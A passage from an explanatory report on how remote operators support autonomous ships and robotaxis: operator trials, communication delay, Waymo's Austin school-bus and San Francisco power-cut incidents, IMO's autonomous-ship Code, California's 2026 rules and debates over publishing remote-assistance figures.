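| A takeover hides the outcome | A crewed trial with counterfactual simulation | How other people would have reacted |
| Operators take over needlessly | The same simulation, and staged encounters on a closed course | Whether staged encounters resemble real ones |
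| The crew do jobs that the steering figure leaves out | Runs in which nobody may repair or adjust anything | Faults too rare to appear during the run |
| Operators miss the software's mistakes | Shadow mode first, then cameras and a second operator | Mistakes that human drivers would also make |
| Errors in shadow mode can't compound | A crewed trial | What happens after each takeover |

The US Navy's 720-hour engine test is run without repairs, but it covers only machinery. A shipowner could test a whole ship this way by telling the crew to behave as passengers unless there is danger, and recording every time they break the rule. Using a support vessel, like the one that first accompanied *Reach Remote 1*, makes the rule easier to keep because it leaves nobody aboard the ship being tested. To measure how often operators miss mistakes, a developer could stage failures on a closed course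 and count how many they catch. This would give at least a rough figure for the share of accidents they prevent, although people who expect a test are probably more alert than on an ordinary night shift.

Simulated outcomes also need checking against a lot of operation with nobody aboard. In 2019, Waymo's vehicles had about 3 contacts per million miles with operators present, or 7.5 counting simulated ones. Over the 65,000 driverless miles that Schwall and colleagues included, those rates would give 0.2 and 0.5 contacts. There was one, when another driver hit the Waymo from behind, but a single crash isn't enough to show which rate is closer to the truth. Over 2 million driverless miles, the rates would give about 6 and 15 contacts, which would usually be enough to tell them apart.

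## What is lost when help comes from a distance?

Once nobody is aboard, people know only what the vehicle's sensors pick up and the data link carries. Crew on a ship's bridge can feel the hull slam into a wave, hear an engine change pitch, smell smoke and look out of any window. An operator in a remote operations centre gets none of this unless an engineer has installed a sensor for it and put its output on a screen, and cameras show only what is in the direction they are pointed.

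A remote operator can't do anything by hand either. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote operator in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. A driver could have got out, checked the student's injuries and waved other cars around. The injuries were minor, so the lack of a driver may have made little difference, but a ship with a fire or a leak may need somebody on board to respond within minutes.

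Remote operators also don't share the danger. The small trials of remote ship control provide some evidence that this makes them less alert to it, and little evidence that it helps them think clearly.

### Ships seen from a desk

Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015), in *From desk to field*, put four master mariners and a ship's engineer in a simulated remote operations centre for two days. The participant acting as operator monitored six uncrewed cargo ships. Each ship had a dashboard with nine panels, 54 in total, that turned yellow for a minor problem and red for a critical one. The participants took different roles in five scenarios: two engine faults, heavy weather, a ship that broke the collision rules, and a difficult approach to an anchorage.

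One operator missed an alarm while busy with other tasks, and some alarms came too late to leave enough time to react. One participant said things happened fast but he "didn't have the sense of the urgency". Another wanted cameras and sound from the ship because "we don't feel the wave, the sound of the engines". But one participant said the system "creates panic".

In the collision scenario, the operator thought he could handle the problem himself and called the captain late. The captain knew nothing about the situation and had to make the final decision based on the operator's account and the shared screens. On a ship's bridge, a captain who is called late can also look out of the window.

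Five people are too few to show how often such mistakes would happen. They had only about two hours of briefing and practice, and some of the software was unfinished. Nobody ran the same scenarios on a ship's bridge, so the trial can't show how much worse people perform at a distance. Unfinished software probably doesn't fully explain the mistakes, though. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* describes a six-person trial with a complete ship's bridge system in which the limits of human perception were still a prominent problem.

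Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, ran a randomised experiment with 32 participants. Each dealt with two simulated incidents. In one, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. In the other, the participant had to notice the event and take over. The experiment varied five conditions:

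| Condition | Alternatives | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Time available to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 |
| Ships to supervise | 1 or 3 | Worse with 3 |
| Decision-support system | With or without | Worse without |
| Watching beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Minor, though it affected boredom |
| Background | Navigators or gamers | Neither group did better |

The result for time fits Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimate that a remote operator would need less than a minute to take control, but the result for three ships suggests that the time needed depends on what else the operator is watching. Evidence on this is still limited. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues relied on expert knowledge to estimate how long a safe takeover of an ocean-going ship takes.

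The small effect of boredom is only mildly reassuring, because a normal watch lasts for hours. The gamers' performance is more surprising, and may mean that much of a navigator's skill depends on cues that don't reach a screen, or just that the incidents were simple enough for beginners.

### Delay

The data link also makes information arrive late. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles how long it takes to travel one way between a vehicle and its remote operators. Their answers, in milliseconds, were:

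| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 | Not stated |
| Waymo, operators overseas | 250 | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not stated | Not stated |

Waymo's delay is two-thirds longer for operators overseas, though the company argued that physical distance matters less than network quality, which may be true in general.

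Delay does far more harm in remote driving than in remote assistance. In the process that experts describe in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a remote driver connects to the car, assesses the situation, and sends driving commands until the car is past the difficulty and can drive itself again. The driver bases every command on delayed video. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, and the delay is 250 milliseconds each way. The video reaches the driver late and the brake command reaches the car late, which adds half a second in total. At 30 mph, the car travels 6.7 metres in that time, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts.

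Steering has a further problem, because the driver keeps correcting an error that has already changed. In a simple model, x is the car's distance from the middle of the lane, τ is the total delay, and the driver moves the car back at a speed proportional to the error on the screen:

x′(t) = −k · x(t − τ).

The number k describes how sharply the driver corrects, and τ is the total delay. If kτ is below about 0.37, the car returns smoothly to the middle. Above that, it overshoots and swings from side to side, and above about 1.57 the swings keep growing. With a delay of half a second, the car returns smoothly only if k is below about 0.74 per second. At that limit, removing most of the error takes a few seconds. Real drivers can anticipate, which helps, but their reaction times make the limit stricter. The practical solution is to correct gently and drive slowly.

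In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), participants steered a mobile robot under six levels of delay. As the delay grew, they drove more slowly but still strayed further from the path. Beyond a certain delay, they became much less able to compensate. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) removed human adaptation by having an automatic controller drive a simulated car, 30 times at each level of delay. Its performance declined nonlinearly, so the same increase in delay did more harm at some levels of delay than at others.

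A faster network would remove only part of the delay in remote driving. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured delays of up to 750 milliseconds between a steering command and the car's response, which depended largely on the car's own steering and control system. The paper judged the remote-driving system safe only below 20 km/h. Tesla's limit for remote driving is similar, at 10 mph (about 16 km/h).

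An average also doesn't show the delays that are hardest to handle. According to *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), earlier research found that remote drivers cope better with small, steady delays than with highly variable ones. A driver can learn to turn the wheel slightly early if the delay is always the same. If May Mobility's operators steered, its worst-case delay of half a second would therefore be more worrying than its average, but the operators only advise and approve.

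Remote assistance doesn't involve constant corrections, so delay matters much less. If the car is standing still and the answer takes 30 seconds, half a second of delay adds less than 2 percent to the wait. The picture may go out of date while the operator is thinking, even with a perfect link, so the car has to check the road again before it moves.

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. Most of the seven companies use remote operators for assistance, so the 300-millisecond figure is a poor standard for them. It is most relevant to Tesla, which didn't disclose its delay.

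### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, in clear weather, a Waymo car with nobody in it stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The operator replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

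Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the operator outdated information, and whether the operator had a US driving licence. The operator was in Novi, Michigan, so neither the longer delay to Waymo's overseas staff nor its policy of accepting foreign licences from them was involved. An ordinary delay is also an unlikely cause, because the school bus's stop arms were still out when the car moved off, and a picture several seconds old should have shown them out too. The NTSB's account is preliminary and it hasn't determined the probable cause, so the operator may have had a poor view, misread a good one or misunderstood the question.

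All seven companies told Markey their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". But when a car is unsure what it sees, such as when it can't read a traffic light, it has little to check the advice against.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose the software thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the bus's signals are active, and treats its operators' answers as 99 percent reliable. After a "No", the chance falls to

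(0.7 × 0.01) / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 2.3%.

If the software had started with 99.9 percent confidence, the same answer would have lowered that to 91 percent, and the car should have stayed where it was. But with confidence that high, the car would have had little reason to send the question. Waymo's software may not work this way, but any car that relies on a person when its software is uncertain can act on that person's mistakes.

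A developer could reduce the risk by having the software require a second operator to agree before it passes anything that might be a loading school bus. This might make the vehicle wait a little longer than necessary, but passing a bus wrongly could kill a child.

A person at the scene might not have done better, since five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The case is still awkward for Waymo because its car had stopped correctly and passed the bus only after getting remote help.

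### Seventy operators and a dark city

If every car has a driver, all the cars can get help at once. Waymo had about 70 remote operators on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026. Suppose every car needed 30 seconds of help at the same moment. The operators would work through the cars 70 at a time:

3,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 42.9, so 43 rounds

42 rounds × 30 seconds = 21 minutes

The last cars would wait 21 minutes before anyone looked at them, and the average wait would be about ten and a half minutes. To cut the longest wait to one minute, Waymo would need 1,000 operators on duty, or one for every three cars.

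A queue forms whenever requests for help arrive faster than operators can answer them. This can happen without the entire fleet needing help at once, which is unlikely. At 30 seconds per request, 70 operators can answer 140 requests a minute. If 160 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than eight minutes to reach an operator.

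Waymo's cars got stuck in a queue like this in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that they can go. Waymo (2026) wrote in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission that some lights were out by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and cars began to wait at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

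Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. If Waymo had 70 operators on duty that evening too, and each answer took 30 seconds, one request from each car every six minutes would have kept them all busy. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of almost two each. The figure of more than 1,500 is the number of stops, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) both give it as the number of stalled robotaxis.

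In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The other stops ended only when somebody went to the car. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had moved two. Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

Most cars recovered, but SFCTA reports that one Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also delayed city dispatchers who were trying to report the problem. They called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

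Some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. This is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately, because an operator could give a good answer to a car at the back of the jam that still couldn't move.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The two accounts are compatible, because the cars followed a cautious rule that made sense for a small fleet, and Waymo hadn't changed the rule or prepared enough staff for a large one.

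Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and can now tell its cars that an area has lost power. A Waymo manager told city supervisors that cars in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check, so the cars have to handle dark signals correctly on their own. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they can, although Waymo hasn't said how many of them an operator confirmed.

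The change also helps only with power cuts. An earthquake would raise different questions and require more people quickly. Waymo told the supervisors it can add operators as demand rises, but wouldn't say how many more it had hired for surges.

### When the link fails

Several developers told Markey that if the link failed, their cars would stop in a fallback state, typically by pulling over. Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can pull over without help. A car that lost its link while waiting for an answer about a blocked lane might have to stay in the lane.

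Stopping is still a good fallback for most cars. A car can stop within seconds, its brakes hold it in place, and someone can usually drive out to it. But dozens of cars stopped at busy junctions, as happened in San Francisco, can be dangerous.

A ship takes much longer to stop and doesn't stay where it stopped. Wind and current carry it along, and an anchor works only where the water is shallow enough. A ship that drifts at 2 knots towards rocks 6 nautical miles away has three hours before it hits them. MUNIN, the European project behind Man and colleagues' trial, nevertheless planned for a ship to stop if it lost contact with shore. Thomas Porathe, who worked on both, later argued that stopping might not be the smartest action. Porathe, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, gives two examples:

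- In mid-ocean, with no other ship within 30 nautical miles, the ship might as well carry on for a while and wait for the link to return.
- In a busy lane of the English Channel, it could check for ships coming up on its starboard quarter, leave the lane, and then hold its position or anchor. Meanwhile it would broadcast recorded warnings by radio.

The second response needs a lot of autonomy, because a ship that people normally steer from shore must be able to get out of traffic by itself, whatever the situation when the link fails. Its software must therefore be able to handle some of the hardest parts of a voyage, even if a remote operator usually does so.

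Porathe also suggests running a copy of the ship's decision-making software ashore, with the same information as the original. If the link failed, the copy would keep predicting what the ship was doing. The operator could follow the prediction during a short interruption, but it would soon be out of date because its data wouldn't include new events, such as a fishing boat changing course. Nobody had tested the idea with operators when he proposed it.

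An aeroplane can't stop, because it has to keep moving to stay in the air. If it loses its link, it has to keep flying on a course that air traffic controllers can predict, then land by itself before it runs out of fuel. It can circle, but that only delays the landing. A small drone can hover or come straight down, which may be safe over an empty field but not over a crowd.

Handing control to a person isn't a reliable fallback either, even if that person is aboard. Porathe cites Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the automation suddenly handed control to the pilots, who couldn't make sense of what they saw. He wants a ship's software to start carrying out its best plan while it alerts the operator, who can then overrule it. That way, the ship is already following a plan if the operator is slow or the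 link is down.

### What people ashore can do better

*Human Factor Issues in Remote Ship Operations* weighs the promise of lower costs, more cargo and greater safety against significant uncertainty about how people will work with the machines and with one another. The safety claim has some basis, because a ship with nobody aboard has no crew to drown or burn. A remote centre can also replace a tired operator with a rested one at any hour, while a ship in mid-ocean must rely on whoever is aboard, however tired they are.

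Remote centres can also share specialists. Kongsberg's workstation lets one chief engineer look after three ships, and Waymo says it has more than 100 specialists on call around the clock for its most serious incidents. Taxi drivers don't have that kind of support. But the trial by Man and colleagues shows two drawbacks. A specialist who wasn't watching has to catch up before helping, and an overconfident operator may not call one in time.

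Developers can learn from one vehicle's trouble and change the whole fleet. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo began updating its cars in every city. A human driver who learned the same lesson would have improved only their own driving.

Even so, a fleet-wide software update may not be enough. In December 2025, before the incident on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for an update because they had been passing stopped school buses. Austin's school district reported further cases on 12 and 14 January, and federal investigators later added one from 25 March, according to the radio station Talk 1370. The car did stop for the bus on 12 January, so the update may have helped, but it couldn't correct the operator's answer.

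## How do regulators turn the record into permission, and what are they shown?

The public knows about the wrong answer in Austin because federal investigators learned what question the car had sent and how the operator replied. A regulator deciding whether a vehicle may run with nobody aboard rarely sees such detail and relies mostly on plans, test results and operating records prepared by the developer. For ships, IMO lets each country decide how much evidence is enough, while California's requirements for cars include a minimum number of miles.

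### Approval under IMO's Code

IMO's Code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026. Because it is voluntary, it matters only where a flag state, the country in which a ship is registered, chooses to apply it. IMO divides approval into five steps:

1. The company develops a preliminary design.
2. The flag state approves the design, along with a plan for testing the ship.
3. The company tests the ship and its systems, partly in simulation.
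4. The flag state gives final approval.
5. The ship operates, under any conditions the flag state has imposed.

The company and the flag state agree beforehand on the criteria for approval, and the basic standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. IMO's chapter on approval sets no minimum number of hours, miles or voyages. The steps in the approval process may overlap.

The third step is circular because a ship must sail to earn the certificate that allows it to sail. IMO's solution is a provisional certificate. The flag state may issue it before the full-scale test if the company has already tested the individual systems, the flag state has accepted any simulation results, and the design documents are up to date. The certificate covers only the period and area the flag state specifies. For example, a small container ship might get six months in one fjord.

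Shortly before IMO adopted the Code, it was still unclear whether the flag state or the coastal state in whose waters the test takes place should issue these certificates, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The final text assigns this task to the "Administration", which in IMO's conventions means the flag state. The resolution that adopted the Code also allows governments to require additional measures within their own jurisdictions, so a company that tests abroad may have to satisfy two authorities.

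The extra safeguards that IMO expects during tests, such as a different mode of operation, will often mean having a crew aboard. A crew makes the test safer, but the record is then less direct evidence of how the ship would perform without one. If a ship that will eventually sail without a crew is tested with two people aboard, the flag state has to judge how much of the record would have been the same without them. IMO's approval chapter doesn't include a method for this, and the difference can be large. In Waymo's year of testing around Phoenix, actual contacts made up only about 40 percent of the total when the company also counted those its operators had apparently prevented.

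IMO also wants remote operators to take part in validating the system in realistic scenarios before the ship gets its certificates, which tests the people along with the software. But remote drivers improve considerably with practice, so a company that validates its ship with its best operators will show the flag state a better result than newly hired operators would produce.

Final approval isn't permanent. A software update that may affect the system's stability, security or compatibility can trigger another survey, and so can a change in the remote centres that may operate the ship. If the company changes how the ship operates, it has to repeat the relevant part of the risk assessment, and the flag state can decide how much work that involves. A certificate also lapses when the ship moves to another flag, and the new flag state should issue its own only when it is fully satisfied. IMO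 treats a record as evidence about one configuration of ship, software and remote centre, which is sensible because an update can quickly change a system's performance. However, a company that updates its software every month could spend a lot of time on surveys.

### A master on land

IMO requires a human master in every mode of operation, but the master may work from a remote operations centre if nobody is aboard. Leite Neves da Luz (2026) explains in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that a ship may have several masters during one voyage, as long as only one is responsible at a time. A master who takes over needs enough time and information to understand the situation, and has to be familiar with the ship and the centre.

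He argues that the main danger is a "capability gap", in which a company makes someone responsible without giving them the information, time or authority to do the job. Suppose an alarm reaches a master ashore 20 seconds before a collision, while the master is dealing with two other ships. The master is formally responsible but may struggle to respond, because short warnings and extra ships both worsened performance in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues.

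Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a flag state must effectively exercise control over its ships and require their masters to help people in danger at sea. A master on land can order an uncrewed ship to turn towards a life raft, but the people in the raft still have to get aboard, so IMO wants rescue equipment that works without a crew. Uneventful voyages don't show whether this equipment works, so the flag state has to ask for a separate test.

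Engineers have a similar difficulty with much of the Code, because IMO sets goals without specifying how to meet them. In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, from the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology (IMarEST), Liam Talbot, who co-chairs an IMarEST group on autonomous ships, gives the example of a ship's operating limits. Somebody has to decide which wave height or visibility marks the limit, how the ship detects that it is nearing that limit, and what evidence would show that its fallback state is safe. Talbot thinks these questions are demanding for a coastal survey vessel and considerably harder for a harbour tug among crewed traffic.

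He supports the goal-based approach because the vessels vary so much and the technology changes quickly, but he worries that every operator, supplier and regulator will interpret the goals separately. Two flag states could then approve similar ships on very different evidence, and shipowners would have a reason to register with whichever required less.

### The experience-building phase

IMO plans to replace the voluntary Code with a binding one, and wants to learn from real ships first. In May 2026 its Maritime Safety Committee agreed to establish an experience-building phase, in which countries and organisations report what happens when they apply the Code. IMO has done this before, with its rules on ballast water. The timetable published by IMO (2026) has three main dates:

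| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2028 | IMO develops the binding code, using results from the phase |
| By 1 July 2030 | IMO adopts it |
| 1 January 2032 | It enters into force |

Several delegations called entry into force in 2032 unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee's working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target of adoption by 2030, though it said IMO might have to revisit that target.

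As of early December 2026, the Code was in use, but the committee had not agreed how to report on it or what the reports should contain. According to IMO, the working group ran out of time to discuss a framework in May, so the committee passed the task to its next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). The group's draft instructions are to develop the framework, a reporting template with defined data fields, and specifications for a shared data repository.

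Some evidence may already be lost because of this gap. A ship that started operating under the Code on 1 July and kept its logs for only IMO's 30-day minimum would have lost its first four and a half months of records by the time the committee met.

Even if the committee agrees on everything in December, only about a year of standard reports will exist when work on the binding code begins in 2028. Suppose 20 ships operate under the Code during 2027, each at sea for half the time, and none has a serious accident. By the 3/n bound, those ten ship-years at sea would be compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 serious accidents per ship-year, or one every three years and four months at sea. Few owners would accept a ship that had accidents so often. Accident counts from this phase are therefore very unlikely to show how safe autonomous ships are, and the phase's value depends on what else people report.

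Countries and industry bodies have proposed different designs. Japan wants a standard feedback form with three categories. South Korea suggests three stages, modelled on the ballast water phase. One Sea, an industry association, also wants standard data, as well as strict deadlines and a search for barriers to adopting the technology. Some delegates wanted to keep the reporting from becoming too burdensome, particularly for developing countries with limited staff. A form that takes too long to fill in will probably lead to fewer or worse reports.

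### What Shahbakhsh would record

*IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)* (2026), which Mehrangiz Shahbakhsh wrote for an association of shipowners and agents, makes the most detailed proposal for what to collect. It lists seven kinds of information. The US Navy's test ship *Nomad* is outside the Code, but its voyage shows what each kind would add to a single percentage, in this case the 98 percent of the distance covered under software control.

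| What she would record | A question it would answer about a voyage like *Nomad*'s |
|---|---|
| Setting, such as open water, channel or port | How did the software do in narrow or busy water? |
| Mode of operation and time spent in each | How many hours did people steer, as well as how many miles? |
| Trial, demonstration or commercial service | Did the ship have a schedule to keep? |
| Crew aboard, remote operators and location of the master | Who could have stepped in, and from where? |
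| Whether control was individual, shared, transferred or unclear | Who was in charge in the Panama Canal? |
| Contact with pilots, tugs, ports and traffic services | Did outsiders have to adapt to the ship? |
| Normal, abnormal, degraded, fallback or emergency condition | Did the ship ever leave its operating limits? |

She says a function may work well in open water but cause trouble in congested water. With her data, a regulator could calculate a separate share for each setting instead of one average for the whole voyage. The entries on people would also record local and remote input separately.

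Shahbakhsh also wants reports of near misses, machinery problems, procedures that didn't work, and failed transfers of control. In a failed transfer, a remote operator might take command without realising that the ship's autopilot is still following its old course. She asks for written accounts as well as numbers, because a ticked box can show that a transfer failed but not what confused the operator.

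These reports would be much more useful if they gave the number of attempted transfers as well as the failures. Three failures in 30 attempts would be alarming, while three in 3,000 might be acceptable. Near misses likewise mean little without the number of ships encountered.

She warns that evidence drawn mainly from "narrow, promotional trials in highly controlled environments" could create false confidence. Promotion is a bigger concern than control, because a tightly controlled trial can still expose the software's limits, as the staged encounters with *SeaZip 3* did. Even a voyage in open sea can be promotional if the developer picks a calm week and publishes only the percentage.

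Voluntary reporting makes the problem worse. If three of ten companies running trials have a failed transfer and only the other seven send in reports, IMO's repository will contain no failed transfers, even if every report is accurate.

Leite Neves da Luz similarly wants the phase to do more than count voyages without casualties. He would test transfers of command between remote centres, poor data links, simultaneous alarms from several ships, software updates that change who does what, and attempts to override the system under time pressure. He thinks more may be learned from near misses and unsuccessful interventions than from routine operation. Planned tests also avoid some of the selection problem, because the flag state can decide in advance what the ship will face and require the result to be reported, good or bad.

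### California's miles

California first permitted driverless testing and deployment on 2 April 2018. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued new rules on 28 April 2026, which California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the most significant update since 2018. The rules took a year and three rounds of public comment, the first of which opened in April 2025, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026).

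California's new rules allow driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds, which the state had previously excluded. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) mentions both freight and public transport. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), every manufacturer also faces stricter requirements for permits, safety cases and reporting. Robotaxi companies must separately satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements did not change.

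A company must test with safety drivers, then without them, before it can deploy. According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, a light vehicle needs 50,000 test miles to reach the next phase, and a heavy truck needs 500,000. A heavy truck therefore needs 1 million miles before deployment, half with a driver and half without. Up to 400,000 miles may come from other jurisdictions if the operating conditions were comparable and the company has equivalent safety data.

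| | IMO's voluntary Code | California's 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| First permission | A provisional certificate for a set period and area | Testing with a safety driver |
| Minimum exposure | None in the approval chapter | 50,000 miles (light) or 500,000 (heavy) to reach the next phase |
| Record from elsewhere | The certificate lapses under a new flag | Up to 400,000 miles may count |

A fixed distance is the same for every company, and no company can negotiate it down. But 50,000 miles is a short distance for measuring safety. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A car ten times as dangerous would still have about a 15 percent chance of covering that distance without an injury crash. Its actual chance would be higher, because a safety driver would prevent some crashes.

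For trucks, a million miles provides more evidence about ordinary crashes but almost none about deaths, because the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used implies only about 0.01 deaths over that distance. California's distances are best understood as a way to expose common faults before the next stage, while evidence about rarer dangers has to come from the safety case.

Within the limit on credit for miles driven elsewhere, a mile in Texas apparently counts as much as a mile in California. The example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* suggests that miles from one setting may need to count for much less in another, even when the new setting is easier. California requires the settings to be comparable, which helps, but "comparable" needs a definition, because a flat desert highway may resemble one part of California much more than another.

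Aurora's driverless miles were all outside California, and an observer was probably within reach of the wheel for most of them. Depending on definitions, those miles could belong with the half driven "with a driver" or the half driven without one, which could make a difference of years to a company entering the state.

California can also withdraw permission for a single type of road. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, largely because of construction-zone incidents that would not have been counted in a crash rate.

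### What a count of disengagements rewards

For years, the figures outsiders quoted most about self-driving tests in California came from disengagement reports, which companies filed with the DMV to show how often a human had taken over or the system had given up control. The reports gave the public some data when companies published little else, but they also let each company influence its own score in at least three ways.

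**Choosing where to drive.** Suppose a car needs a takeover every 100 miles downtown and every 10,000 miles on the freeway. If it drives 100,000 miles, split equally between the two, it has 505 takeovers, or one every 198 miles. If the company shifts the split to 90% freeway, the car has 109 takeovers, or one every 917 miles. The published rate improves more than fourfold with the same software, but the company learns less because the car drives fewer miles downtown, where it has the most trouble.

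Waymo's 2019 data from Phoenix show how much the rate of exits from automated mode depends on which exits are counted. There was about one every 226 miles in total, but only one every 226,000 miles when counting just the 27 that, according to simulation, prevented a contact. A rule that covers only takeovers "related to safety" would give a rate somewhere in between, and the company would have to decide which takeovers qualify.

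**Influencing the operators.** Each time a safety driver takes over early, the company's count of takeovers goes up, and waiting to see whether the car recovers may avoid that. Some drivers who know the count is public may wait longer, even if no manager tells them to, and a takeover half a second late can end in a crash. This is the most serious of the three because it makes the test itself more dangerous.

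System failures are a better measure than takeovers in one respect, because they depend less on how nervous the safety driver is. CCJ gives them, along with crash reports, as examples of the safety data a company needs to get credit for miles driven outside California. But a company can still lower its failure count by choosing easy roads, and someone has to define a failure. When a car stops for a plastic bag, an engineer could record a perception failure or a cautious success.

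Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, argued in a 2018 article on governing self-driving cars that public road tests involve society learning as well as machines learning. He asked who is learning, what they learn and how. On this view, a company that tests on a public street exposes cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers to some of the risk of an experiment they didn't sign up for, and keeps most of what it learns.

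His question is a useful check on any measure. From a disengagement rate, the public can learn roughly how a company is doing, but little about where the car has trouble or what a cyclist should expect from it. City officials could plan for a power cut if they knew that robotaxis often stopped at dark traffic lights, but knowing the number of miles between disengagements wouldn't help them.

### Seven refusals

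Disengagement counts were designed for cars with someone at the wheel. When the driver's seat is empty, the equivalent measure is how often remote operators help. In February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, and later made further inquiries. The companies answered many of the questions, including where their remote operators work and what licences those operators hold, but all seven refused to say how often the operators intervene.

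Markey's report doesn't give the companies' reasons, but May Mobility fairly points out that nobody has standardised the numbers. If a car stops at a blocked road and an operator answers three questions in a row, one company could count one session and another three interventions. The second company would look three times as dependent on people.

But this is a better reason to set a standard than to publish nothing. The companies are unlikely to agree on one by themselves while none of them has to publish anything. PlusAI, which wasn't among the seven, has published the share of its trips that needed no remote assistance, so a developer can publish its figures without waiting for the others.

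Companies may have other reasons that they prefer not to state. A competitor could use the frequency of remote help to estimate how many people a company employs per car, and so how close it is to making money. The number might also embarrass a company that has told investors its cars drive themselves. Only the competitive concern is a legitimate reason for a regulator to keep the number confidential.

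The frequency of help is a little less useful on its own than Markey's office suggests in treating it as critical information about how autonomous the cars are. A car that requests confirmation of ten easy decisions a day may be safer than one that requests help once, after it has already driven into a closed lane. The kind of help matters too. An intervention at Tesla can mean that a person drives the car, but at Aurora it can't, and a single rate for all seven companies would combine the two kinds.

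The report's stronger points are that no federal standards govern remote assistance and that the right safeguards depend on whether someone is still in the driver's seat. If a remote assistant gives a wrong answer to a car with a safety driver, the driver can still correct the mistake.

### Should companies have to publish?

The simplest argument for compulsory publication is that people who share the road or the sea with these vehicles bear part of the risk and can't otherwise check what a company claims. Regulators also benefit, because university researchers, insurers and rival companies may notice something in the figures that a small government office has missed. Developers could learn from one another too. Waymo discovered in San Francisco that a precaution for dark traffic lights could overwhelm its remote operators, and another robotaxi company could have the same weakness without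 knowing it.

The main argument against making companies publish how often their cars request remote help is that the figure soon becomes a target. A company can lower it by making the cars better or by letting them guess more often. Waymo's decision after the power cut to let its cars ask less often about dark traffic signals was probably sensible, but it would have lowered a published rate whether or not the cars handled the signals well.

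Publication could also discourage honest reports. A shipping company with two autonomous vessels has too few for an average to conceal one failed transfer of control. If it reports one, everyone in the industry will know which ship was involved and probably which operator. The master might then describe the event as a planned handover. Getting detailed accounts of such failures is more important to IMO than making them public immediately.

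These objections are strong against publishing one headline rate, or every raw report with names attached. They are weaker against publishing a few figures together, with common definitions:

- hours and distance, divided by setting;
- remote help, divided into advice, approval and remote driving;
- how long vehicles waited for an answer;
- how often staff had to go to the vehicle;
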